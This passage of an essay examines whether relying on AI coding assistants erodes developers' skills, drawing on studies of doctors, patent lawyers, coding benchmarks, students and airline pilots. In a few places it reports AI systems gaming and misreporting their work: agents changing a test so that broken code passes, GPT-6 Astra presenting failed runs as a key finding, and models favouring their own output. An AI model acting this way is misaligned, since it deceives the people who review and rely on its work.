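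The last row of the table is another reason for doubt. AI should help doctors find more adenomas, yet they found them less often with it than they had without it a few months earlier. This is what we would expect if the patients or working conditions had changed in a way that lowered both later rates, with and without AI. Alternatively, the doctors may have come to rely on the AI so much that they searched less carefully even when it was on.

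The drop is hard to attribute to disuse, because these highly experienced doctors still did 47% of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that continuous use of AI may make doctors less motivated, focused and responsible when they have to decide without it. That would be a lapse of attention rather than a loss of skill, and it might pass quickly once the AI was gone.

Programmers could have the same problem. A developer used to an agent catching mistakes might read code less carefully and do badly on an unaided test without having forgotten anything. The missed bugs would do just as much damage, but refresher training in debugging would not be the obvious remedy.

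### Patent lawyers, senior and junior

A more rigorous experiment, with patent lawyers, reached nearly the opposite result. The labour economist David Autor and six Google researchers published it in autumn 2026 as *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* The plan Autor registered, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (2025), was to give about two-thirds of the lawyers training and a specialised AI tool for drafting and criticising patents, which they would also use in their everyday work. The rest would work as before. A computer randomly chose who got the tool, and outside experts scored the lawyers' work without knowing who had it.

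*AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on a study of 133 lawyers at 11 American firms, 91 of whom completed all of it. Lawyers with the AI tool wrote better patent drafts than those without it, by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90.

At 90 days, everyone also had to review and correct patent drafts without AI. The lawyers who had used the tool for three months outscored the control group by 0.32 standard deviations, according to the newsletter The Signal. Using AI seems to have improved their unaided judgement on average.

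The senior lawyers scored 0.45 standard deviations above their counterparts in the control group. Lawyers with less than seven years' experience gained nothing on average, and their scores became more spread out, according to a summary on a Korean programming forum, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026). Yet the tool had improved the juniors' drafts more than the seniors'. Autor warned young professionals about "the illusion of competence" in an interview with Fortune (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'*).

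The result for juniors is very uncertain. Only 24 juniors did the unaided review, seven of them in the control group. With so few people, an estimate of zero has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.9 to +0.9, so the juniors could have gained as much as the seniors or lost a lot. Nearly a third of the lawyers dropped out before the end, and Google paid for the experiment and supplied the tool.

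Correcting a draft is a lot like reviewing an agent's code, so the finding about senior lawyers is the best evidence so far that working with AI need not erode an expert's ability to supervise it. The finding does not rule out other losses, because the unaided test covered reviewing but not drafting. A lawyer could get better at reviewing while getting slower at writing a patent from scratch. The lawyers were also trained to use the tool, and many developers never get such training.

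Experience could plausibly explain this difference. Someone who knows what a good patent looks like can learn by comparing the AI's version with their own idea of it, which a beginner can't do. The senior engineer at Anthropic gave much the same reason for not worrying, and Lehmann and colleagues found that AI helped students who already knew more. If this explanation is right, experienced developers are safer than juniors as long as their judgement stays sharp. However, the doctors and lawyers had used AI for at most about three months when researchers tested them, and many developers have now relied on it for much longer.

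## Whether the skills at risk are still needed

Programmers have lost a major skill before without much harm. Early programmers wrote in assembly language, which spells out each instruction to the processor. Compilers, which translate more readable languages into these instructions, took over that work, and most programmers today could not write a page of assembly. If AI coding assistants bring a similar change, developers who forget how to write Python or trace a bug will not miss those skills.

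### The case for letting the skills go

*The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of research on AI and compilers, describes a language model that turns a problem description into a program as "the ultimate compiler front-end". The front end is the part of a compiler that reads what the programmer wrote.

AI tools are also improving much faster than people forget. METR measures this with a "time horizon", the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes half the time. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, it was doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year, since

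2^(12 / 3.6) ≈ 10.

A developer whose debugging gets a little rustier each year may never notice, because the tool has more than made up the difference.

Developers who stop typing code have more time for other work. In *Coding with AI*, Chang, Cao and colleagues (2025) analysed 57 YouTube videos in which experienced practitioners discussed AI coding. They conclude that developers are moving from writing code to writing specifications and reviewing the results. Dijkstra made a similar argument against Kraft in 1978. If this argument is right, developers who keep practising the old skills have less time to get good at the new ones.

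Compiler writers and security researchers still read assembly, as do programmers who need code to run as fast as possible. Most programmers could forget it because a few specialists were enough. So even if AI is like a compiler, some people will have to keep the old skills, and the open question is how many.

### Why nobody reads a compiler's output

Programmers can ignore assembly because programming languages have exact rules for what each line of code means. Any correct compiler will therefore produce instructions with the same effect, and anyone who wants to know what the program does can read the original code. Compilers have bugs, but so few that when a program misbehaves, the fault is nearly always in the programmer's own code.

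A request in English has no such rules. Suppose a developer asks an agent for a button that deletes a customer's account. The developer doesn't say what should happen to unpaid invoices or who may press the button. The agent has to decide both, and a different model might decide differently while still doing what the developer asked. To find out what the program does about invoices, someone has to read the code or think to test that case.

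Practitioners in Chang and colleagues' videos contrast older code generators, which always give the same output for the same input, with AI models, whose output varies. The variation probably matters less than the missing rules, because a model that always gave the same answer could still be wrong.

Wrong code can also look right. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, analysed 1,154 posts from developer discussions on Reddit and Hacker News. One developer described AI-written code that stopped partway through handling a request, skipping most of the checks on what the user was allowed to do. Such code can work perfectly in a demonstration because the presenter has permission. The researchers found these discussions by searching for "AI slop" in September 2025, so they collected complaints about older models, which are weak evidence of how common such errors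 are now.

Some researchers are trying to make AI more like a compiler. In *Djinnlang* (2026), an experimental programming language, the programmer writes a precise specification and an AI model writes the code, together with a proof that the code satisfies it. A separate program, the verifier, checks the proof and returns any errors to the model. Programmers then almost never need to read the code, but they still need to read and write specifications. The proof can't catch a requirement that the specification leaves out, such as how to handle unpaid invoices. Most developers who use AI today don't write specifications this precise.

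### How much checking AI-written code still needs

A model's time horizon is the amount of human labour it can replace with a 50% chance of success. In a note for METR (2026), one of the researchers behind the measure warned against taking a horizon of 27 hours to mean that a model can work unsupervised for that long. Half of the attempts at tasks of that length fail, and someone or something has to identify the failures.

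A computer can check the answers to METR's longest tasks. Models do worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Work inside companies also seems to be harder for AI than benchmarks suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates extrapolated from METR's measurements with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own use of AI. The extrapolated length of tasks that a model completes 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The extrapolation relies on scores from other benchmarks, which may account for part of the gap, but even a large error would probably not account for all of it.

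The test closest to ordinary code review is Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). More than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, and wrote down what a change must do before they would accept it. Some of these requirements are "blockers". Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explained in *Introducing FrontierCode* that a maintainer would refuse outright any solution that fails a blocker, and that such a solution scores zero. Other solutions earn a score for quality.

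In October 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Neither number is a pass rate. The overall score is the share of solutions without a blocker, multiplied by the average quality of those solutions. Since quality cannot exceed 100%, Fable 5.2 must have passed at least 49.1% of the time. If its passing solutions averaged 85%, for example, it passed

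49.1 / 85 ≈ 58%

of the time, and a maintainer would have refused the other 42%.

The prompts leave out things that a good colleague would infer. In one kind of task, the prompt describes a bug in one part of the program but does not mention that a similar part has the same bug. A thorough programmer would fix both. If the AI fixes only the bug described, a reviewer who reads just the changed lines will see a correct fix and miss the second bug, which is in code the AI did not change.

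Human programmers don't always meet this standard either. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's model answer differs from the change that the project originally accepted, and its checks often turned up subtle cases that the original code handled badly. An AI agent found one of these flaws, a security hole, during the checking. But Cognition does not report how human programmers would score on the same tasks, so nobody can say from this test whether AI-written changes need more checking than a colleague's. (Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, and has an interest in how people see such tests.)

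Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested models on code from companies' private systems, which the models could not have seen in training. Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 38.8%. With only ten tasks, a couple of unusually hard ones could have lowered that figure a lot.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work, which includes chart design and research planning as well as coding and data analysis. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models met 65% of Epoch's requirements for its employees. In one task, GPT-6 Astra planned and ran a small experiment on other AI models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Its report would have looked fine to a reader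 who did not know how such experiments go wrong.

Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that, by November, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but no model met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although it roughly ties with Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so teams cannot tell from a model's benchmark scores how closely they need to check its work. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for teams that hope to have AI do the checking.

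Epoch has already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Checking will probably become unnecessary for one kind of task after another, starting with routine work. The other tests are deliberately hard, and an assistant surely fails less often at renaming a button than at a FrontierCode task. None of them measures how often the everyday changes that developers accept contain a mistake, which a team would need to know to decide how much to check.

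### Whether programming knowledge helps people direct AI

Knowing how to program may help people get better results from AI even if they never look at the code. Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) tested this in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*. They gave 100 university students in Zurich a chat window and a working view of the application the AI was building, but the students could not see or edit the code. Programming knowledge could therefore help them only to describe what they wanted and to notice what was wrong with the result.

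All the students had completed an introductory computer science course and had used AI for programming. They prompted Claude Sonnet 4 to rebuild one sample application, add features to another, and copy a third whose labels gave no clue to its purpose. They could try out the samples but got no written description to paste into the chat. One of the researchers scored the results without knowing who had made them. The students also took a 12-question programming test and a 16-question test of general reasoning, and wrote a short essay explaining a technical concept to a non-expert.

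The table shows how strongly the students' knowledge and writing correlated with their scores for the applications. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

| | Correlation with application score | After allowing for general reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Programming test | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Essay | 0.29 | 0.19 (not significant) |

The applications scored 45 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 19. A student one standard deviation above average on the programming test would therefore be expected to score about

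0.39 × 19 ≈ 7 points

above average. Programming knowledge and writing together account for about 21% of the differences between students, so most of what made someone good at this was something else.

The 0.28 is also probably too high. The reasoning test was short and not very consistent, so controlling for it removes only part of the influence of reasoning ability. A standard correction for this lowers the figure to about 0.20. Programming knowledge still seems to help, but the study can't show that it does, because nobody assigned students to learn programming. Those who learned more may also have been more careful or more interested in software.

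This result seems to conflict with the zic-zac-zoe experiment, where prior skill did not predict the quality of the games that students made with an agent. But those students had a list of requirements, and nearly all of them pasted it in, while Thorgeirsson and colleagues' students had to work out what to ask for. Programming knowledge may matter little when developers are given a specification and more when they have to write it, which is the part of the job that is supposed to be growing.

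Students who said they used AI more often made slightly worse applications (a correlation of −0.26) and wrote worse essays (−0.28), though they did no worse on the programming test. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that heavy use may weaken people's writing, or that weak writers may use AI more. They had not planned this comparison, and it cannot show which explanation is right.

Sonnet 4 came out in May 2025, and newer models need less guidance to build a small application. Knowing how to program may therefore be less of an advantage now, at least for projects of this size.

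### Syntax, debugging, reading and design

Syntax recall is the skill most like writing assembly. AI tools supply the right commas and function names, and compilers and editors catch many of the remaining mistakes. Developers need to recognise syntax to read code, but that is much easier than producing it from memory, and little is lost if their recall fades.

Demand for routine debugging is also falling, and people are left with the bugs the agent could not solve. Developers in the posts Baltes and colleagues studied complained of agents that got stuck in "death loops" of confident but wrong fixes, or that changed a test so that broken code would pass. Newer models probably do this less. But a developer who takes over from a stuck agent is in much the same position as Bainbridge's operators in an emergency. Organisations may need few people who can do this, just as they need few who can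 read assembly, provided those people are available when something breaks.

If anything, reading code has become more important. The practitioners in Chang and colleagues' videos described code review as the new primary skill. Reading code will stay important as long as people have to approve code without a proof that it is correct. If tools like Djinnlang spread, people will instead have to read specifications with the same care, because a missing case is just as easy to overlook there.

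System design means deciding what parts a system should have, what to reuse, and what must never happen. Of the four skills, it is the one AI is least able to replace for now. FrontierCode says that models struggle with unstated constraints and the long-term consequences of a change, and the models METR tested did worst on tasks that needed judgement.

But people may learn to design systems partly by spending years reading and debugging them. A Hacker News commenter quoted by Baltes and colleagues called this a "Catch-22", because using AI well takes an experienced engineer, and engineers used to get their experience by doing the work that AI now does. If so, debugging could be worth practising even after nobody needs it for its own sake. Assembly is a partial counterexample, since generations of programmers became good designers without it. They still wrote and debugged programs every day,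 though, and no study has followed people who learned to design software without doing either.

### When better AI makes up for weaker reviewers

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A team accepts 1,000 AI-written changes a month, and 5% of them arrive with an error. Its reviewers catch 80% of the errors. The number that get through is

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 10.

A few years later, the AI makes errors in only 1% of changes, but the reviewers are out of practice and catch only 40% of them. Now

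1,000 × 0.01 × 0.60 = 6

get through. The software is better than before even though the reviewers are worse. But cheaper code tends to mean more code. If the team now accepts 2,000 changes a month, 12 errors get through, more than at the start.

| | Errors missed, 1,000 changes | Errors missed, 2,000 changes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% error rate, reviewers catch 80% | 10 | 20 |
| 1% error rate, reviewers catch 40% | 6 | 12 |
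| 1% error rate, reviewers catch 80% | 2 | 4 |

In the last row, the same AI is paired with reviewers who have kept their skills, and only 2 errors get through instead of 6. People tend to leave this row out, and comparing only 6 with 10 makes the loss of skill look harmless. A better AI leaves fewer errors for reviewers to catch, but the weaker reviewers would still let through three times as many as skilled ones. Whether preventing four extra errors a month justifies keeping reviewers in practice depends on what the errors do. A team that builds internal dashboards may reasonably accept them, while one that handles payments may not.

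The example also assumes that all errors are equally easy to catch. As models improve, the obvious errors will probably disappear first, so more of the remaining ones will be like the second bug that nobody mentioned. Reviewers would then catch a smaller share of errors even if they had lost no skill. Having more changes to review has the same effect, because it leaves less time for each one. One team in Baltes and colleagues' posts reported 30 proposed changes a day for six reviewers, or five each on top of their other work.

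If coding assistants improve enough, developers will no longer need the skill to catch their errors. At a 1% error rate, a team that did no review would let through 10 errors per 1,000 changes, the same as at the start. A team that could tolerate only one error per 1,000 changes would need the rate to fall to 0.1%. Compilers are the extreme case, since they make so few errors that programmers can do without the skill to catch them.

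A team would need a lot of evidence to know that its AI had reached that point. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%, the team would have to examine about 3,000 changes and find no errors. The people examining them would also have to read code well enough to catch any errors that were there.

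## What airlines require of pilots to keep up manual flying

Airline pilots are in much the same position as code reviewers whose AI rarely makes mistakes. The autopilot flies most of each flight, and the pilots have to take over on the few occasions when it can't. People who write about software often hold aviation up as a model for keeping skills alive, and many of them say that pilots must log a set number of hours of manual flying. (Manual flying means controlling the aircraft by hand with the autopilot off, and sometimes with other automatic aids off as well.)

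US rules set no quota for manual flying. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, requires pilots to perform certain manoeuvres by hand at fixed intervals, mostly in a simulator. It advises but does not require airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights, and it discourages quotas that lack scientific support.

### What US rules make pilots do

Section 121.439 of the federal aviation regulations sets the minimum of recent experience. The government's online text, eCFR's *Pilot qualification*, requires at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. Pilots may do all of them in a simulator. The section does not mention the autopilot, so someone who takes the controls only for the last minute before touchdown still gets credit for the landing. Pilots who miss the deadline must make three more takeoffs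 and landings under a check pilot's supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure. For relief pilots on international flights, renewing their landings in a simulator has "always been a routine chore", according to Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*

Pilots also have to pass regular checks. Section 121.441, reproduced in LegalFix's *Proficiency checks*, requires a captain to have passed a proficiency check within the past 12 months and to have completed either another check or an approved simulator course within the past six months.

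Section 121.423 comes closest to a rule about manual flying. It requires what eCFR's *Pilots* calls "extended envelope training", in which pilots fly outside their normal conditions. This training must take place in an advanced simulator unless the FAA temporarily approves another method.

| Required training | Interval |
|---|---|
| Slow flight, by hand | 24 months |
| Loss of reliable airspeed readings, by hand | 24 months |
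| Instrument departure and arrival, by hand | 24 months |
| Recovery from an upset (an extreme attitude or speed) | 24 months |
| Recovery from a full stall | 24 months |
| Recovery from a bounced landing | 36 months |

Other parts of the regulations also require a takeoff with a simulated engine failure and a hand-flown approach on reduced power, according to the FAA's advisory circular *Flightpath Management* (2022).

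These requirements are substantial, but they concern what a pilot can do on the day of a check or training session. None sets a minimum number of hours of manual flying, and a pilot could meet them all without ever hand-flying a passenger aircraft for more than a few minutes at a time.

### What the FAA only recommends

In January 2013, the FAA issued a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, after an analysis of flight data found an increase in manual handling errors. The alert encouraged airlines to give pilots chances to fly by hand on ordinary flights, for instance when the workload was low.

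In a second, more specific alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), the FAA said airlines should "permit and encourage" manual flying, at least periodically for a whole departure and arrival, and potentially for a whole flight. The captain should decide each time, considering factors such as weather, traffic and fatigue. The FAA advised against blanket rules, such as never flying by hand at night, and against quotas unsupported by scientific evidence, such as "shall fly manually at least 10 hrs./month". The requirement that software writers attribute to aviation is very close to the FAA's example of a quota to avoid.

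In its 2022 circular, the FAA repeats this advice and calls for "validated" scientific evidence before anyone sets a quota. The FAA states that the circular's contents "do not have the force and effect of law". It still listed the circular as active in October 2025. As of July 2026, the rules on recent experience and extended envelope training did not require a minimum number of hours.

A quota in hours would also be hard to define, because pilots can switch off several aids separately. The autopilot moves the controls, the autothrottle sets engine power, and the flight director shows the pilot which way to steer. The FAA counts many combinations as manual flying, including some with the flight director on. A pilot could meet a simple ten-hour quota by following the flight director's cues, but would get little practice at working out where to go.

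Europe's position is similar. According to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), a trade press report, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) updated its bulletin on the subject in June 2025. EASA recommends that pilots properly assess the risk when manual flying is involved. Halldale also reports a survey of just over 20 airlines worldwide by the training consultancy IDT. All the European respondents said their pilots practised manual flying both in simulators and on ordinary flights, but the respondents as a whole disagreed about whether any of this practice should become mandatory.

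### Air France 447 and the origin of the rules

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Without reliable readings, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, at night and near storms. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

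The aircraft was still controllable when the autopilot disconnected. If the pilots had held a normal attitude and power setting, it would have kept flying until the readings returned about a minute later. The crew never realized that the aircraft had stalled, even though the stall warning sounded for long periods. They therefore had at least as much trouble understanding the situation as moving the controls.

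The US rule originated before this accident, although people often cite the accident as the reason for the modern rules, and American pilots now have to practise the failure that started it. FAA's *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013), which created section 121.423, grew out of a proposal that the agency published in January 2009, almost five months before the crash. Congress passed a law in 2010 ordering the FAA to finish the rule, after a different stall accident in February 2009. A Colgan Air turboprop had crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people, after its captain responded to a stall warning by pulling back on the controls. Airlines had until March 2019 to comply with the rule's extended envelope requirement, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

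An FAA team had already reported in 1996 that crews had trouble managing automated systems and keeping track of what their aircraft were doing. In September 2013, a follow-up review by regulators, industry and researchers, *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, recommended that every airline have a clear policy on how its crews control the aircraft's path, whether by hand or with automation. The FAA later took its concerns to the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation. Niles's *FAA Wants Action On Declining Pilot Skills* quotes the FAA as warning that pilots without enough manual experience "may be hesitant" to take control when automation fails.

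Accidents can show that a particular crew handled an aircraft badly, but they are poor evidence of a general decline in flying skill. Crews that take over from the autopilot successfully rarely make the news, and pilots also stalled aircraft before automation. Researchers have looked for a decline by testing ordinary pilots in simulators.

### Steering the aircraft and knowing where it is

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports the best-known test. Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA. They had an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, including 623 in the previous year. Each pilot flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach (in which the pilot abandons the landing and climbs away), and the researchers varied how much of the automation the pilots could use.

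The first part tested how well pilots could read the instruments and move the controls. On arrival, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 1 of 48 cases with the autopilot on and 10 of 96 when flying by hand. They did worst on the missed approach, where they failed to meet 14 of 64 assigned speeds. They made few other errors. The researchers concluded that these skills were mostly intact but a little rusty.

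The second part tested navigation. A modern aircraft has a flight management computer, which follows the planned route and shows the aircraft's position on a map. The researchers took the computer away and had pilots navigate with radio beacons and paper charts. All but one tuned the first beacon correctly, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next:

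- seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, by two nautical miles or more;
- six did not fly the published heading afterwards;
- three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach.

Only one pilot made none of the errors on the researchers' list. Casner told Inside Science that pilots have to build a picture of the flight in their heads and keep updating it, which he called "flat-out intellectual work."

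In the third part, the researchers secretly disabled the system that warns of faulty instruments, then made three instruments fail.

| Failure | Mentioned a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

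The airspeed failure was similar to the one on Air France 447. Fourteen of the 16 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, which was the correct response and the opposite of what the Air France pilot did. But half of them set off the warning at least four times before they solved the problem, and one did so 13 times.

These results have become the standard evidence that the thinking part of flying fades faster than the physical part. They are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it, because the study tested 16 pilots only once and nobody had tested them earlier in their careers. Even a pilot in full practice may be more likely to miss a go-around point than to drift 300 feet.

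The pilots had also used their hand-flying skills more, which may partly explain why those skills stayed sharper. Eleven of the pilots said they at least sometimes flew by hand with the flight director on, while none ever practised navigating by radio beacon. The copilot in the simulator was working for the researchers and had instructions not to point out mistakes. A real copilot would probably have caught some of them.

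An older experiment, which Casner and colleagues set out to follow up, provides better evidence for the distinction. In a study published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments, then tested them again after four months without any flying. Their control of the aircraft had barely suffered, but their memory for procedures and other mental skills had clearly deteriorated. Because the researchers had measured the pilots' skills before the break, this was a real test of decay. However, these pilots had stopped flying completely, whereas an airline pilot watches the automation fly several times a week.

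Watching could preserve the mental skills if the pilot follows along. About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues had pilots report whether they were thinking about the flight or something else. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed indication failed (0.76). With only 16 pilots, the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Pilots may lose the skill because they habitually stop paying attention. But some pilots may simply be less attentive than others and make more errors for that reason, regardless of what they have practised.

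### Recent practice counts for more than total experience

In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) had 66 pilots from one airline fly a Boeing 737 simulator with one engine shut down and no autopilot, autothrottle or flight director. They had to line up with the runway in a crosswind using basic instruments, then climb away on the remaining engine because cloud hid the runway. An examiner graded them while the simulator recorded their control movements and how closely they kept to the correct path and speed.

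All the pilots had just passed their regular licence check, but the examiners judged that 22% had tolerable but clearly weaker manual skill that should not be an example to others. The grading seems to have been reliable, since a second examiner independently scored 16 of the flights and disagreed about only one.

Total flying hours did not predict performance on any measure. Recent practice did. In the previous month, the pilots had made an average of three approaches with the autopilot off from an early stage, though some had made ten and some none. After Ebbatson adjusted for total hours, pilots with more of these approaches held a steadier speed on the way down to the runway (a correlation of −0.44 between recent approaches and variation in speed). Recent practice therefore accounts for about

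0.44² ≈ 19%

of the differences between pilots in how steadily they held their speed. That is an important thing to be good at, because poor control of airspeed contributes to many accidents that involve weak handling.

However, Ebbatson had 74 measures of performance across the three phases of the exercise, and at the usual significance threshold about four would have appeared related to recent practice by chance. Twelve appeared related, so some of the relationships are probably real, but the exact strength of any one of them is uncertain.

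The same pattern appears in *Flying the Needles*, a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots. Recent practice predicted the precision of their manual approaches much better than total experience or time since flight school did. Pilots on long-haul fleets did worse. They make fewer landings than short-haul pilots because their flights are longer and often carry extra crew who share the work.

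These studies have the same weakness as the research on programmers. Nobody assigned the pilots an amount of practice, and Ebbatson suggests that a pilot's own attitude partly determines how much they fly by hand. Confident, capable pilots may switch the autopilot off more often because they already fly well. The long-haul comparison is less affected by this problem because the difference in practice comes largely from the kind of flying, though pilots don't end up on long-haul fleets at random either.

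Pilots' opinions only partly agree with the tests. Of the pilots Ebbatson tested, 77% thought flying automated aircraft had weakened their manual skills. In a 2013 survey by the European regulator, 80% of 151 respondents said basic flying skills decline without practice, according to AIN's *Pilots Speak Out on Automation in EASA Survey* (2013). Yet pilots may overestimate their own skills. Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. They believed they had kept a high level of skill, but their average performance on all five was below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate.

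### Whether the required practice works

The rules are based on the reasonable assumption that practising a manoeuvre keeps a pilot able to do it. None of the studies above tested this by giving some pilots extra practice and comparing them with others, and none measured accidents. The evidence that recent practice helps is therefore only suggestive, and it provides little basis for deciding how much practice is enough.

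In the study by Casner and colleagues, seven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings during their airline's regular training, but they handled the three instrument failures no better than the nine who did not. The groups were too small to reveal anything but a very large benefit. Still, the researchers' explanation is plausible: airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, so pilots learn those rather than how to work out an unfamiliar one.

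The FAA also warned in the 2022 circular that pilots know many of the required hand-flown exercises well, and that passing them may not reveal a pilot's true skill. Flying only the last few miles to the runway, with the aircraft already set up to land, shows just that the pilot can steer. The exercise has to start much earlier to test whether the pilot can also plan a descent, manage speed and deal with changing instructions from air traffic control. The FAA suggests a hand-flown approach from 20 miles out, without the flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from controllers. Ebbatson's results support the FAA's concern, since about a fifth of the pilots who had just passed their check flew noticeably worse on an exercise they had not rehearsed.

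The 24-month interval is another reason for doubt. In the meta-analysis of skill retention discussed earlier, trained accuracy had a half-life of about six and a half months of disuse. Airline pilots have practised far more than most of the people in those studies and fly regularly, so they probably retain basic handling for much longer. But they almost never meet a full stall or a total loss of airspeed readings between training sessions, so they can go two years without practising responses that have to be immediate.

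Casner ran his tests several years before airlines had to train every pilot to fly without reliable airspeed readings, so the results do not show whether that training works. Repeating the experiment with pilots trained under the current rule could help show whether it does, particularly if the pilots did not expect the failure.

The FAA was unsure whether airlines had followed its advice on manual flying during ordinary flights. It prepared the *Survey of Industry's Response to Safety Alert for Operators (SAFO) 17007* (2022) to ask US operators how they had put the 2017 recommendations into practice.

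### Why pilots still fly by hand so little

Most airlines require pilots to use automation for almost all phases of flight, according to Niles. They have good reasons, since the FAA credits automation with making flying safer and more precise, and some procedures and airspace require the autopilot. For example, airliners pass only 1,000 feet above or below each other in much of the airspace where they cruise, and the FAA's 2013 alert suggested that pilots practise manual flying elsewhere.

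That leaves mainly the climb and the descent, which is another difficulty for a quota. The pilots in Ebbatson's study made an average of 25 flights a month. If two pilots take turns at the controls, each of them flies about 12.5 of those, and ten hours of manual flying a month would come to

10 × 60 / 12.5 = 48 minutes

on every one. On a short flight that could be most of the time in the air. A long-haul pilot, who makes only a few flights a month, would have to hand-fly for hours during the cruise, where there is little to learn and the autopilot is often compulsory.

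Practising with passengers on board also carries some risk. Ebbatson begins with an Airbus A321 crew who were returning to East Midlands airport in England in good weather and decided to fly the approach by hand. They forgot to select a setting on the flight director, so it did not prompt them to descend. They were only slightly too high when they noticed, and they switched the flight director off and continued on basic instruments. The pilot could not keep the approach stable, let the speed fall too low and raised the nose steeply just before touchdown, and the tail hit the runway. Investigators found nothing wrong with the aircraft and judged the pilot's manual skill inadequate. More practice might have prevented the accident, but leaving the autopilot on would also have prevented it.

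Airlines must weigh a small, immediate risk on each practice flight against a benefit that may come years later, in an emergency that most pilots never face. Individual pilots have even more reason not to practise, because airlines analyse recorded flight data for departures from normal limits, and a hand-flown approach is more likely to produce one. Respondents to the survey in Halldale said fear of showing up in this data was high, and that pilots "don't want to show up as being the bad guys". Less experienced pilots practised less than experienced ones, though they presumably had more to gain.

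Readers who commented on Niles's article, many of them airline pilots, described the same pressure. One said they could hand-fly several types of aircraft but kept the autopilot on at busy airports to protect their licence, because tracking systems now report small deviations automatically. Another, with 24,000 hours, had often flown large Boeings without the flight director or autothrottle on ordinary flights. The airline's manual allowed it, but so few pilots did it that many colleagues thought it was prohibited.

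## Whether programmers should be required to code by hand

Advocates of hand-coding usually ask only that programmers keep writing some code themselves, even when an AI tool could do it faster. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, suggest the word "keepskilling" for this, alongside upskilling and reskilling. They want software companies to adopt policies that maintain developers' core skills, and they point to pilots, who sometimes land by hand to stay in practice. They also want each team to decide which parts of its software people must still understand for themselves.

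An experiment by Borg and colleagues bears on whether programmers should be required to code by hand, though it did not test such a requirement. In late 2024, 76 people, nearly all professional developers, added a feature to a Java web application, about half of them with AI. Another 75 people then each extended one of the resulting programs without AI, and the researchers randomly assigned them programs written with or without AI. The median time was 136 minutes for programs written with AI and 173 minutes for those written without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. So developers could take over AI-assisted code by hand about as easily as code written without AI. But Borg and colleagues think theirs may be one of the last large samples of developers whom AI had not yet fundamentally affected. The result might be different if someone repeated the second half with people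 who have used AI agents for years.

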